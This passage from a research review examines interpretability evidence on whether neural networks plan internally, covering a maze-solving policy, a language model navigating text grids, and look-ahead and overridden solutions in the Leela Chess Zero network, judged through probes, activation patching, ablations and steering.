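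To test for planning, researchers would have to edit any representation of the route without changing the destination. They might look for activations that represent a square the mouse will cross several moves later, change them, and see whether the next move changes. Mini and colleagues, who were studying goals, did not try this. In the earlier blog post, Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses the cheese channels.

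The July 2023 follow-up post reports that channel 121 in the last convolutional layer tends to be high when the route to the cheese leads up, and channel 73 when it leads right. Both are less reliable when the cheese is far from its training region. In 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom right corner, modifying channel 121 raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52%. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* hypothesizes that many components each push for a direction, and the mouse moves in the direction with the strongest total. But the components could be heuristics, or they could be passing on the first step of a route that earlier layers worked out.

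### A language model on a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked similar questions about GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model receives a grid map as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and the goal. It writes out some reasoning and chooses one move, then does the same with the updated map. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes without loops.

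The network's behaviour looked goal-directed in most respects. It made more mistakes on larger and more maze-like grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. But when the door was removed and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

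They then trained probes on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model reasons, and from the end of the reasoning, just before it gives its move. One probe predicted what each square of the grid contained. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear version had an accuracy of only 39%, while a small neural network reached about 76%. The probe usually identified the goal square, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its best guess was on average less than two squares away from the goal.

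| What the probes read | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Distance to the goal | Wrong by 3.2 steps on average | Wrong by 2.7 steps on average |
| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| Next five moves, all correct | 7.3% | Lower |

The map was in the prompt, so the first result shows only that the model had kept a rough version of it to the end of the prompt. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) reports that smaller transformers trained on mazes represent which squares connect, and that activating representations of extra connections changes the networks' behaviour accordingly. But an agent can have a map and a goal without having worked out a route.

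The last two rows are the evidence about plans. Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to predict up to ten future moves at once, and compared it with a very weak baseline, random guessing among four directions, which would get five moves in a row right only 0.1% of the time. A decoder that had information only about which two directions led towards the goal could pick one and always predict a straight line. If the agent continued straight 70% of the time, this decoder would get five moves right in about 0.5 × 0.7⁴ = 12% of cases, compared with 7.3% for the real decoder. So the result may reflect information about where the goal is rather than a plan for reaching it.

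The model has usually settled on a move by the end of its reasoning, which makes the improvement in predicting its next move less surprising. Any planning in the written reasoning is not internal planning. Arghal and colleagues interpret the whole pattern as a shift during reasoning from a broad picture of the grid and the longer route towards the immediate choice.

### Comparing the decoded map with the moves

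If the model's picture of the grid is inaccurate, it might make moves that are wrong on the real grid but right according to that picture. Arghal and colleagues tested this by calculating the best moves on each decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the decoded one. They conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

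This is a useful way to compare internal representations with behaviour, but I doubt the numbers support such a strong conclusion. Overall, about 87% of the model's moves fitted the real grid, while 82.5% fitted the decoded one. Depending on the size of the grid, 61% to 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded grid were right on the real one. The decoded grid therefore often lacked information that the model had, perhaps because the model could read the prompt again while reasoning. Some wrong moves would also match the decoded grid by chance, since shifting the goal by a square or two can make a different direction best.

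Arghal and colleagues used activation patching on pairs of 7 × 7 grids in which the agent or the goal had moved, so that the best moves differed. They patched activations from one run into the other. Patching a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 runs. Patching every layer at once changed it only at the map's tokens or at the token just before the answer. The first is close to replacing the map itself, and the second may only copy a finished decision. Neither intervention isolates a goal, so although the goal's location can be decoded from this model, nobody has shown which internal copy of it guides the moves.

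The contrast with the mouse, which researchers could redirect by editing one number, may arise because patching one layer of a transformer leaves the activations in earlier layers unchanged. Later tokens can still read the original map from those activations. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) propose that a language model repeatedly reads the goal from the task description, compares it with the progress so far and pursues what remains, rather than carrying the goal forward from token to token.

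Sen Sharma and colleagues studied a model that was writing code for two to four listed sub-tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads whose combined output encodes the next sub-task before the model starts on it. When they transplanted this output from a Python program into a C++ one, the model began the same sub-task in C++ about 87% of the time, though the language model used to grade the results also accepted partial solutions. Here too, the first search had missed some of the heads involved. The 122 heads were enough to sustain the behaviour when most other heads in the upper layers had no access to the sub-task's description. But when the researchers blocked the 122 heads instead, the model still did the task, and its performance dropped sharply only when they blocked a broader set of 250. The experiment shows that a goal can be moved between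 programs in different languages, but the prompt had already listed the sub-tasks, so the model did not need to plan what to do next.

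## Testing whether a chess network uses its future moves

A network can represent a mouse's destination, or the next item on a list of coding tasks, without working out how to reach it. Chess allows a more direct test for planning, because a good move sometimes makes sense only because of a later one. For example, a player may give up a knight so that a rook can deliver checkmate on the next turn. If a network finds the knight move, researchers can look for a representation of the rook move and test whether the network's choice of the knight move depends on it.

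Chess engines usually look ahead using a search program that tries out moves and has a network evaluate the resulting positions. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play without such a program. They trained transformers to predict how Stockfish 16, a leading search-based engine, would rate each legal move. Their largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Its rating against other programs was only 2299. Nearly every game leads to positions that were not in the training data, so the network can't simply have memorized its moves.

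These results do not establish how the network chooses its moves. Ruoss and colleagues point out that a transformer might spread the steps of a search over its layers, in which case deeper networks should be able to look further ahead. They compared networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% again with 32. The plateau might mean that any look-ahead stays shallow, or that the networks build complex patterns out of simple ones and eight layers are enough for most of this.

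### One forward pass and 64 squares

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine that normally combines a network with a search program. Jenner and colleagues studied the network alone. A Leela network slightly smaller than theirs has reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess, playing without search.

Leela suits the question better than the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained. Their network rates one legal move per forward pass, and ordinary code then picks the move with the highest rating, so the comparison between moves happens outside the network. Leela gives every legal move a probability in a single pass, so any look-ahead or comparison of lines of play has to happen inside the network.

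The version that Jenner and colleagues used has 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and 109 million parameters, with one position for each square of the board. Two small output modules share this main body. The value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and the policy head scores the moves. To score a move, the policy head uses only the final activations on the square that the piece leaves and the square where it lands:

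score of move = a(departure square) · b(landing square)

where small MLPs compute the vectors a and b from the activations on the two squares. This suggested where to look. If information about the present move ends up on that move's squares, then information about a future move might sit on the future move's squares in earlier layers.

Some features of Leela's training and design affect what the results can show. The network was trained to predict the outcome of searches by an earlier version of Leela, which rewarded it for anticipating what a search would find, although nothing in its design made it search. Some information about how pieces move is also built in, because the input for each square includes the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move. Leela normally receives the last eight board positions, but Jenner and colleagues retrained it slightly to need only the current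 one, so that they could alter positions without inventing a plausible history for each. The retrained network played as well as the original.

### Choosing the puzzles

In the paper's main example, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to h4, giving checkmate. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the knight move is the first, the capture is the second and the rook move is the third.

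They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move, and filtered them using Little Demon 2, a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters.

| Condition for keeping a puzzle | What it helps to rule out | Bias it adds |
|---|---|---|
| The weak network gives each of the player's correct moves at most 10% | Puzzles that simple patterns can solve | Favours unusual positions, especially sacrifices |
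| Leela gives each of them at least 50% | Cases in which nobody knows which future line to look for | Leaves out Leela's failures |
| The weak network gives the opponent's reply at least 50% | Lines that branch after the first move | Leaves out positions where the player must prepare for several replies |

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the total. In the blog post written with colleagues, Jenner reports that early results on unfiltered puzzles were noisy and often small, but became much cleaner without the puzzles that the weak network could solve.

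The weak network's failures show only that a small network's heuristics were not enough. Leela has about 280 times as many parameters and could hold far more elaborate heuristics, so the filter rules out only the simplest rival explanation.

It also raises the share of puzzles whose first two moves land on the same square, from 47% in the original collection to 83%. In these puzzles, the player usually sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it. The effects that Jenner and colleagues found are generally much weaker when the two squares differ, so their main results mostly reflect sacrifices.

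### Choosing the small changes

Activation patching requires a second, corrupted board for each puzzle. A program generated a few hundred candidates per position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece to an empty square. It kept a candidate only if Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10%, so that patching had an effect to trace. It also required that the weak network's log odds for that move fall by no more than 0.2, which excludes obvious changes such as a new pawn that attacks the landing square.

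The program also discarded changes that greatly improved the player's position. If a change lets the player take the opponent's queen, for example, the old best move is no longer best, for reasons unrelated to the original tactic. From the remaining candidates, the program chose the one that least altered the weak network's preferences.

This procedure guarantees that Leela's choice depends on a detail that the weak network mostly misses, so finding that some activations carry this detail would be unsurprising. The experiment could reveal where those activations are and whether their location is related to future moves.

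### The rook's square matters before the rook moves

Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time and measured the change in the log odds of the correct first move. The altered square mattered most in the early layers, and the landing square of the first move, which the policy head uses directly, mattered most in the late layers. Both effects follow from how the network is built. More surprisingly, the landing square of the third move was unusually important in the middle layers.

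In layer 10, patching this square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. The log odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50%. After a reduction of 1.88, the odds are e^−1.88 ≈ 0.153, so

p = 0.153 / (1 + 0.153) ≈ 0.13

The correct move thus falls from 50% to 13%. If it had started at 90%, it would fall to about 58%.

For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle and averaged those maxima. The average was 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% only to about 37%. This comparison is demanding because it sets the largest of 61 effects against the effect at one square that the researchers had chosen in advance.

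The effects vary a lot around the average. Jenner told Filan (2024), in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that they are often large where they appear but absent in some puzzles. The team looked at some of these exceptions by hand and often found a reasonable explanation, though Jenner conceded that this might not convince readers.

The landing square of the opponent's reply showed no comparable effect, even in puzzles where it differed from the other two. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply from the network does not make the player's first move look worse. The second explanation makes sense, since an attack that works against the best defence should also work against a poorer one. Still, this experiment provides no evidence that Leela works out the reply.

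### Cutting connections between squares

If the rook's future square influences the choice of the knight move, information has to travel from that square to the knight's landing square. When Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. Each head has 4,096 attention entries, one for each pair of the 64 squares. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest entry in L12H12 was the one that carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first.

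Setting this single entry to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention entries in the network, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would take a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero had a much smaller effect.

This result is also limited, because in most puzzles the reduction was smaller than 1.5. In puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, the comparison reverses, and the other 4,095 entries together matter more than the single entry. L12H12 may have a different function in those positions.

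A second ablation bears on whether Leela evaluates the future move or only represents it. Many of Leela's attention heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. Jenner and colleagues inspected examples and identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They suspected that the rook heads help determine what a rook would do after reaching h4, so they stopped these heads from carrying information out of h4. They left the connection between h4 and the rook's current square intact so that the network could still represent the move.

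This test used only puzzles with more than three moves, because a line that ends with the third move leaves few consequences to work out. The ablation lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Applying the same ablation to heads for other piece types, or to a random square, made little difference.

This is the best evidence in the paper that Leela's choice depends on what a future move would lead to. But comparing with a random square is a fairly weak test, because most squares are irrelevant to any given tactic. A stricter test would block information leaving another important square, such as the rook's current square. The piece-movement heads probably also have simpler uses, as Jenner and colleagues acknowledge.

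### Reading the third move

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to find the third move's landing square. They gave it the same form as the query–key match in an attention head. For each candidate square y, the probe computes

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_first)

where h_y is the activation vector on y, h_first is the vector on the first move's landing square, and U and V are learned matrices. The square with the highest score is the prediction. After layer 12, the probe was correct in 92% of puzzles that it had not trained on. On a copy of Leela with random weights, the accuracy was 15%.

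The comparison shows that training put the information there, but not what kind of information it is. The probe might also do well on a network that had learned to recognize promising squares for a rook. The filters make the task easier too, since every puzzle has a forced line that Leela goes on to play correctly. A probe on the weak network would be another useful baseline. If it could also decode the third move in puzzles where that network misses the first, decoding the third move from Leela would be little evidence of how Leela finds the first.

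Nobody has used the probe to steer Leela. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction often damages performance, but that other changes of similar size do too. Jenner also said the team had no result in which adding a vector made the network switch to a different move. In the maze network, researchers could redirect the mouse by editing a single number. The chess experiments show that Leela's play depends on certain information, but not that writing a different future move into the activations would make it choose the first move that prepares for that one.

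### Longer lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, counting the present move as the first, so the seventh is the player's own fourth. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. The effect was small for the seventh move, and a probe predicted that move's landing square only slightly better than it did on a network with random weights, so seven moves seem to be about the limit of the network's look-ahead.

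The size of the effect depended heavily on how the moves fit together. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, and found a pattern in any three consecutive moves by player, opponent and player:

| Where the three moves land | Typical situation | Effect of patching the last landing square |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | The opponent captures the player's piece, and the player moves elsewhere | Strong |
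| A, B, C | All three land on different squares | Moderate |
| A, C, C | The player captures the piece that the opponent has just moved | Weak |

The order was the same whether the last of these was the third or the fifth move, and it held partly for the seventh. L12H12 also carried information back from the fifth move's square in some types of puzzle. The same head would be unlikely to do the same job at different points in a line if Leela had learned each tactic separately, so this regularity suggests that the network reuses the same mechanisms, although some types of puzzle did not fit the pattern.

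However, L12H12 mattered more in puzzles that lead to checkmate, and another head in the same layer mattered more in puzzles that don't. For some types of puzzle, no single head made much difference. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot show whether Leela is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

### Two lines at once

None of this shows that Leela searches. To test for search, Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gives two first moves a probability of at least 30% each, and in which each move has its own clear continuation. Only about 600 of the four million puzzles on Lichess met all the conditions. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the probability Leela gave to the other line's first move.

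We would expect this result from a network that compares two lines. But the probabilities of all the moves must add up to 100%, so anything that lowers one move's probability raises the others. Leela could score each first move separately, using that move's own continuation, with the comparison happening only in the policy head. Whether this counts as search depends partly on the definition. It would involve more than one future, and the choice would depend on which scored higher, but neither line would affect how the network evaluates the other. Cruz's samples were also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each group analysed.

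Jenner described a more revealing test to Filan. In a few puzzles with two winning first moves, the team interfered with one move, and the network's estimate of its winning chances stayed high. When they interfered with both, the estimate fell by more than the two separate effects combined. This is harder to explain by separate scoring, because the value head produces one estimate for the whole position, and that estimate apparently stayed high as long as one of the two lines worked. The team tried the test on a handful of positions, found it difficult to automate and left it out of the paper.

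In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. They approximated its MLPs and attention with interpretable features, then found the 100 features that most influenced each of the two most probable moves. The two sets shared about 13 features on average, but only about three when the network gave one move a much higher probability than the other. Removing a feature also affected later features for the same move far more than those for the other move.

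Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning, and it fits the idea that Leela scores moves separately. It is evidence about possible futures only where the features represent those futures. Many of the features they could label describe the present board, such as the squares a bishop can reach, and others mark threats a move or two away. In one example, they also found the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had reported and recovered more of its intermediate steps.

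Their main example shows how far BT4 can be from a reliable search. White can checkmate immediately with the queen, yet the network gives this move only 28.8% and gives a pawn capture 35.8%. Removing White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, raises the winning move to 91.7%. A program that searched just one move deep would find the checkmate with or without the pawn. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) takes puzzles that Leela solves in its middle layers and then gets wrong, and repeats the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on them.

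### The case for multi-move patterns

p.b., a user of the online forum LessWrong, accepts much of this evidence but interprets it differently. In a comment on the post by Jenner and colleagues, p.b. suggested that Leela recognizes multi-move patterns. During training, the network might learn that moving the knight to g6 is often good when the enemy king stands in the corner, another piece covers its escape square and a rook is ready to reach the h-file. It would later learn exceptions, such as when a black knight guards h4 or a black bishop can drop back and block the check.

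A network with this pattern also needs information about h4, so interfering with that square would stop it from choosing the knight move correctly. In p.b.'s view, such experiments cannot distinguish the two possibilities even in principle, because they show that the network has the necessary information, while the dispute is about how it produced that information. A general look-ahead procedure should handle a combination of pieces that never occurred in training, whereas a learned pattern should miss an exception that was absent from training.

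Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary between the two. A network might learn the tactic for these exact squares, for the mirror image as well, for rook checkmates along any file, or for all kinds of trapped pieces. Each of these mechanisms would be more general than the last. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle and cited its attention heads, which do similar things in many different positions.

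To separate the possibilities, p.b. proposed training a network both to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, but leaving one tactic out of the checkmate examples only. A network that looks ahead could follow its own good moves to the end and still recognize the checkmate. Jenner answered that the result would depend on how broad the missing tactic was and how much computation the two tasks shared. The tasks would probably share most of the network, so even a network that recognized the checkmate might only be applying a pattern it had learned from choosing moves.

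### Does Leela know that it is winning?

*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (p.b., 2024) compares the existing Leela network's choice of move with its value head's estimate of the outcome. If Leela plays the first move of a mating attack because it has computed the checkmate, the value head should estimate that a win is almost certain. The estimate may be lower if Leela chose the move because it fits a pattern.

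The positions came from a German collection of composed chess problems, which are often deliberately unlike positions from real games. After checking the solutions with Stockfish, p.b. kept 1,895 problems with exactly one winning move. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of them. Three results counted against search:

- Leela did better on longer checkmates than on shorter ones, although longer ones require more calculation.
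- In the checkmates that it solved, its estimated chance of winning averaged about 40%, however long the solution was. In those that it missed, the figure was about 30%.
- When White had far fewer pieces than Black, the estimate fell to zero on average even in problems that Leela solved.

From this, p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation cannot account for a substantial part of Leela's success in puzzles, but allowed that some look-ahead might occasionally contribute.

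On these problems, most of the correct first moves probably came from something other than finding the forced checkmate, because a network that had found it should not put its chances of winning at 40%. Jenner similarly suggested that the problems are so hard that Leela often picks the right move because it looks natural. The paper's puzzles exclude many such cases, since the weak network had to miss the first move.

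The results for different lengths are harder to interpret. As p.b. notes, composers tend to give short problems more surprising first moves, which would make them harder for a network that relies on patterns. But a checkmate in two takes three moves as Jenner counts them, and the chess experiments found their largest effects in that range. Leela should do well there if its look-ahead were general. One likely reason it doesn't is that composed problems often give Black several defences, each needing a different answer, while Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles with one obvious reply. Leela may be able to follow a forced line but not handle a branching one.

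In the published version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues also repeated their interventions while measuring the value head's estimated chance of winning instead of the probability of the correct move. The results were similar, and the connection through L12H12 mattered to both outputs. Leela's evaluation of the position in these puzzles therefore depends on information at the future move's square. This is compatible with p.b.'s findings, which concern a different kind of position. Comparing Leela's winning estimates in solved and unsolved Lichess puzzles would be an easy way to find out how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of puzzles.

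### Which rung Leela reaches

The third move is clearly decodable from Leela's activations. There is also good evidence for look-ahead, at least in tactical positions with an obvious reply, and especially in sacrifices. The interventions affect the choice of the first move, the most important square is the one the hypothesis predicted, and part of the effect depends on a connection between the two moves' squares.

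Leela could use multi-move patterns and still look ahead. If it represents the rook's arrival on h4 and chooses the knight move partly because of that, it is looking ahead in the sense used here, even if it learned to do so only for a narrow family of attacks. It would not be looking ahead if it represented only present facts, such as that h4 is unguarded and the rook can reach it. The ablation of the rook heads makes this explanation less likely, because it left the rook's path to h4 intact and blocked what follows from there. The explanation remains possible because those heads also carry information about the current board.

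The evidence for search is only suggestive. Cruz found that the continuations of two rival moves both matter. Jenner's unpublished test suggests that the network actually compares them, but that test covered very few positions. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines. Even if it does, adding an external search still improves its play considerably. In tests by Ruoss and colleagues, a Leela network of the same series solved 88.6% of puzzles with its policy head alone and 99.6% with 400 simulated continuations.

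Leela arguably meets Bush and colleagues' definition of planning in the positions where blocking the consequences of the third move changes the first move. The evidence is weakest for the opponent's reply, which a chess plan has to include. Cruz could decode the replies with a probe, but patching their squares had no clear effect of its own.

How often Leela uses these mechanisms is also uncertain. In the post by Jenner and colleagues, Jenner reports that they are much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions. When an intervention has no effect, Leela may not be looking ahead, or heuristics may already be enough to find the move. Jenner guesses that some look-ahead always takes place but often has little influence.

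Nobody has shown that Leela reaches the top rung, which requires an explicitly represented objective. Jenner and colleagues did not look for one, and Jenner thinks Leela is unlikely to have one that researchers could swap for another. The network could compare lines using many separate rules about good positions, with no single representation of winning. Jenner says the experiments would not show whether Leela is trying to win at chess or pursuing some other objective that usually leads to the same moves.

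## Checking whether the planned move is the one played

Look-ahead is only one influence on Leela's choice of move, and others can outweigh it. The original look-ahead experiments used only puzzles that Leela solves, so they could not show how often this happens. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek looked for such cases and found thousands of positions in which an earlier layer ranks the winning move first but Leela plays a different move (*Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2025; revised in 2026 as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*).

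### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to read moves from layers before the last. For each layer, they set the output of all later attention and MLP blocks to zero, kept the rescaling steps in between, and passed the result to the policy head. This gives a probability for every legal move at every layer. Some versions of the technique train a decoder to reproduce the network's final output, but that training would penalize the disagreements with the final output that Sandmann and colleagues wanted to find.

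They then entered each layer's readout in a tournament as if it were a separate chess program. The table shows some of the ratings, next to the readouts for one position in which Black can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen. Leela's 15 layers are numbered from 0, so layer 13 is the second to last.

| Readout after | Tournament rating | Probability of the winning capture |
|---|---|---|
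| Input only | 351 | 0.5% |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 45.7% |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 66.5% |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 59.3% |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 88.3% |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 30.6% |
| Last layer (Leela's output) | 2268 | 5.8% |

Playing strength rises with every layer, slowly in the middle and steeply after layer 11. The last layer adds about 600 Elo points, enough for an expected score of about 97% against the readout from layer 13. But in this position, the probability of the winning capture drops from 88% to 6% over the last two layers, and Leela plays a losing queen retreat instead.

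A readout from layer 12 gives the move Leela would play if the later layers contributed nothing, so a different final move need not mean that Leela made a decision and then reversed it. Early readouts can also be right for poor reasons. In the example, layer 0 gives 98% of the probability to the four captures the queen can make, and three of them lose. A crude bias toward captures is enough to rank the right move first, long before L12H12, the attention head that carries look-ahead information, has run.

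### Puzzles solved and then forgotten

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct first move is the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the output. They filtered the Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues did. They also required Leela to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves after the earlier ones, so that it could finish the combination if given the first move. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, and a similar selection gave 23,601 solved ones for comparison. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice and 45.6% end in checkmate. In about two thirds of the forgotten puzzles, Leela plays a quiet move instead of the correct one.

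Many of Leela's mistakes are cases of forgetting. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela fails about 1,140, and the published percentages imply that it forgets roughly 450 of these. Several other Leela networks forget puzzles too.

The definition is broad, however, because a puzzle can count as forgotten if the correct move ranks first at just one early layer. By layer 13, the correct move still ranks first in only 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles. A move can also lose first place because a rival's score rises, even if its own score hasn't fallen. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) avoids this problem by tracking a move's raw score instead of its rank.

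Sandmann and colleagues played each legal move in the forgotten puzzles and ran Leela again on the resulting position. Its value head rated the correct move highest in 97.0% of these puzzles, but because the network was run on positions after the move, this is weak evidence that it can identify the move from the puzzle position alone. In the puzzle position itself, the value head's estimate of the chance of winning averages only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles. In the example, it estimates a 96% chance of losing before the queen captures on f1 and a 99.8% chance of winning afterwards.

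The gap between solved and unsolved puzzles is much wider in these averages than it was on composed problems, so the choice of puzzles probably explains part of the earlier disagreement over whether Leela represents its position as winning. The 21.6% also makes it doubtful that Leela has fully computed the win in forgotten puzzles. However, the value head reads only the last layer, so an earlier layer might have held a better estimate. Applying the layer readout to the value head would test this.

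### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and got results similar to those for solved puzzles. Patching the landing square of the third move had an unusually large effect on the correct first move. They counted look-ahead as present if this effect exceeded 95% of the effects of patching a random square, and 85.9% of the puzzles they could test met this standard. A probe decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Of four other attention heads that Cruz had linked to look-ahead, two behaved like L12H12 and two had no visible effect.

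Sandmann and colleagues also cut the single connection in L12H12 that carries information from the third move's square to the first's. In the example, this lowered the probability Leela gave the winning capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. The result suggests that the look-ahead still raises the probability of the correct move but something else outweighs it. This differs slightly from their statement that the model computes the solution "but does not use it".

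A further test examined whether look-ahead was responsible for the correct choice at layer 13. Among puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first at that layer, cutting the L12H12 connection displaced the move from first place in 29.9% of cases, compared with 5.8% for cutting the head's strongest other connection. Look-ahead therefore accounts for some of these intermediate solutions. In the rest, the information may have travelled by another route, or heuristics may have been enough to favour the move.

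### Where the winning move gets lost

Sandmann and colleagues trace the override mostly to the last layer's MLP (its feed-forward sublayer). This MLP's output is far larger than any earlier MLP's, in ordinary positions too. On forgotten puzzles, the correct move's median probability falls from 26% at layer 13 to 16% in the network's final output, while on solved puzzles it rises from 47% to 80%.

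The last layer can't be the only cause of the forgetting, since in more than half of the forgotten puzzles the correct move had already lost first place before that layer. In the example, the log odds of the winning capture fell by 2.8 in layer 13 and by another 2.0 in the last layer.

If these positions had come up in training, Leela would have been trained towards the correct move rather than the safer one it played. Its policy head learns to match the results of a search, so Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on each puzzle with the original training settings. The resulting target gave the correct move an average probability of 93.1%. Layer 13 was closer to the target than the output was in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones. The last layer seems to apply something that usually helps but does harm in the forgotten puzzles.

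Search mostly hides the problem in the full chess engine. The engine finds the correct move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when it searches only eight positions, and in 99.1% when it searches 2,048.

### Does steering prove that caution is to blame?

Sandmann and colleagues suspected a "safety prior", a learned preference for safe moves that is sensible in most games. To measure it, they used hand-written scoring terms from Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine, for features such as king safety and threats. For each layer they calculated

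preference for a feature = Σ (probability of a move × change in the feature's score after that move)

In 10,000 positions from games between engines, Leela's early and middle layers tended to favour moves that threaten the opponent, while later layers shifted towards moves that protect Leela's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

They then calculated which direction in the activations most increases Leela's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and steered against it at layer 13. This raised the share of puzzles solved in the general set from 88.6% to about 92.5%. Leela solved 519 puzzles it had failed before, and failed 129 it had solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the setting.

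This is good evidence that the winning move can still be recovered late in the network. Steering with random vectors helped far less. Sandmann and colleagues chose the best setting on one half of the general set and tested it on the other half, and in all 200 repetitions a safety-related feature came out best. Steering as early as layer 2 also worked. In the forgotten puzzles it recovered, it barely changed the middle layers' readouts, and about three quarters of the gain appeared in the last layer, as expected if steering weakens an override.

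But with the vector, Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Together with the other published figures, this implies that about 240 of the 519 gains came from puzzles in which there was no correct choice to override. Steering must therefore have a more general effect, and the obvious candidate is that it makes Leela more willing to attack. That would help with puzzles, since the solutions to 98.3% of the forgotten ones start with a capture, a check or a sacrifice.

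Sandmann and colleagues tested a version of this objection by measuring how strongly each Stockfish feature marks such moves. Features that marked them more strongly tended to steer better, but three of the four safety-related features steered better than this trend predicted. The fourth, the safety of Leela's own king, steered only slightly better than predicted.

Another Leela network missed a checkmate in one move, but a general preference for safety fits this case only loosely. Lin and colleagues trace the miss to features that give too much weight to the defensive role of the pawn on g2, which is a narrower fault. They describe the move the network preferred as more conservative, though that move is itself a capture with check.

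The safety prior is therefore a plausible contributor, but the steering result doesn't prove that it is the main cause. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not described how the network implements this prior. A useful further test would be to steer Leela in positions where a tempting sacrifice fails. If steering removes only misplaced caution, Leela should play more sound sacrifices without playing many more unsound ones.

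### Telling a missing plan from an overridden one

The interventions detect look-ahead in most of the forgotten puzzles, even though Leela gets all of them wrong. Someone who tested only its answers to these puzzles might conclude that it doesn't look ahead. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that planning is absent.

A researcher could just as easily make the opposite mistake by finding the look-ahead mechanism and using it to predict Leela's play. The prediction would be wrong in every forgotten puzzle where the mechanism favours the winning move. This report's definition of internal planning includes acting on the plan, so a plan that shifts the probabilities without changing the chosen move does not count. Sandmann and colleagues point to similar overrides in language models, where false examples in a prompt can displace a correct answer that was decodable at a middle layer.

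To tell these cases apart, a tester has to intervene on the plan and on its suspected rival, separately and together, while watching both a late internal readout and the final move:

| Intervention | The plan decides the move | The plan exists but is overridden | No plan is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the plan's connection | Readout and final move both change | Readout changes, final move stays | Neither changes |
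| Weaken the rival | Final move stays | Final move becomes the planned one | Final move may change for other reasons |
| Do both | Final move changes | Planned move does not return | Same result as weakening the rival alone |

The combined intervention would also test the main doubt about the steering result, which is that steering may recover the winning move only by making Leela more aggressive. In that case, cutting the look-ahead connections first should leave most of the recoveries in place. The cut should prevent many of them if steering works by letting the look-ahead influence which move is played.

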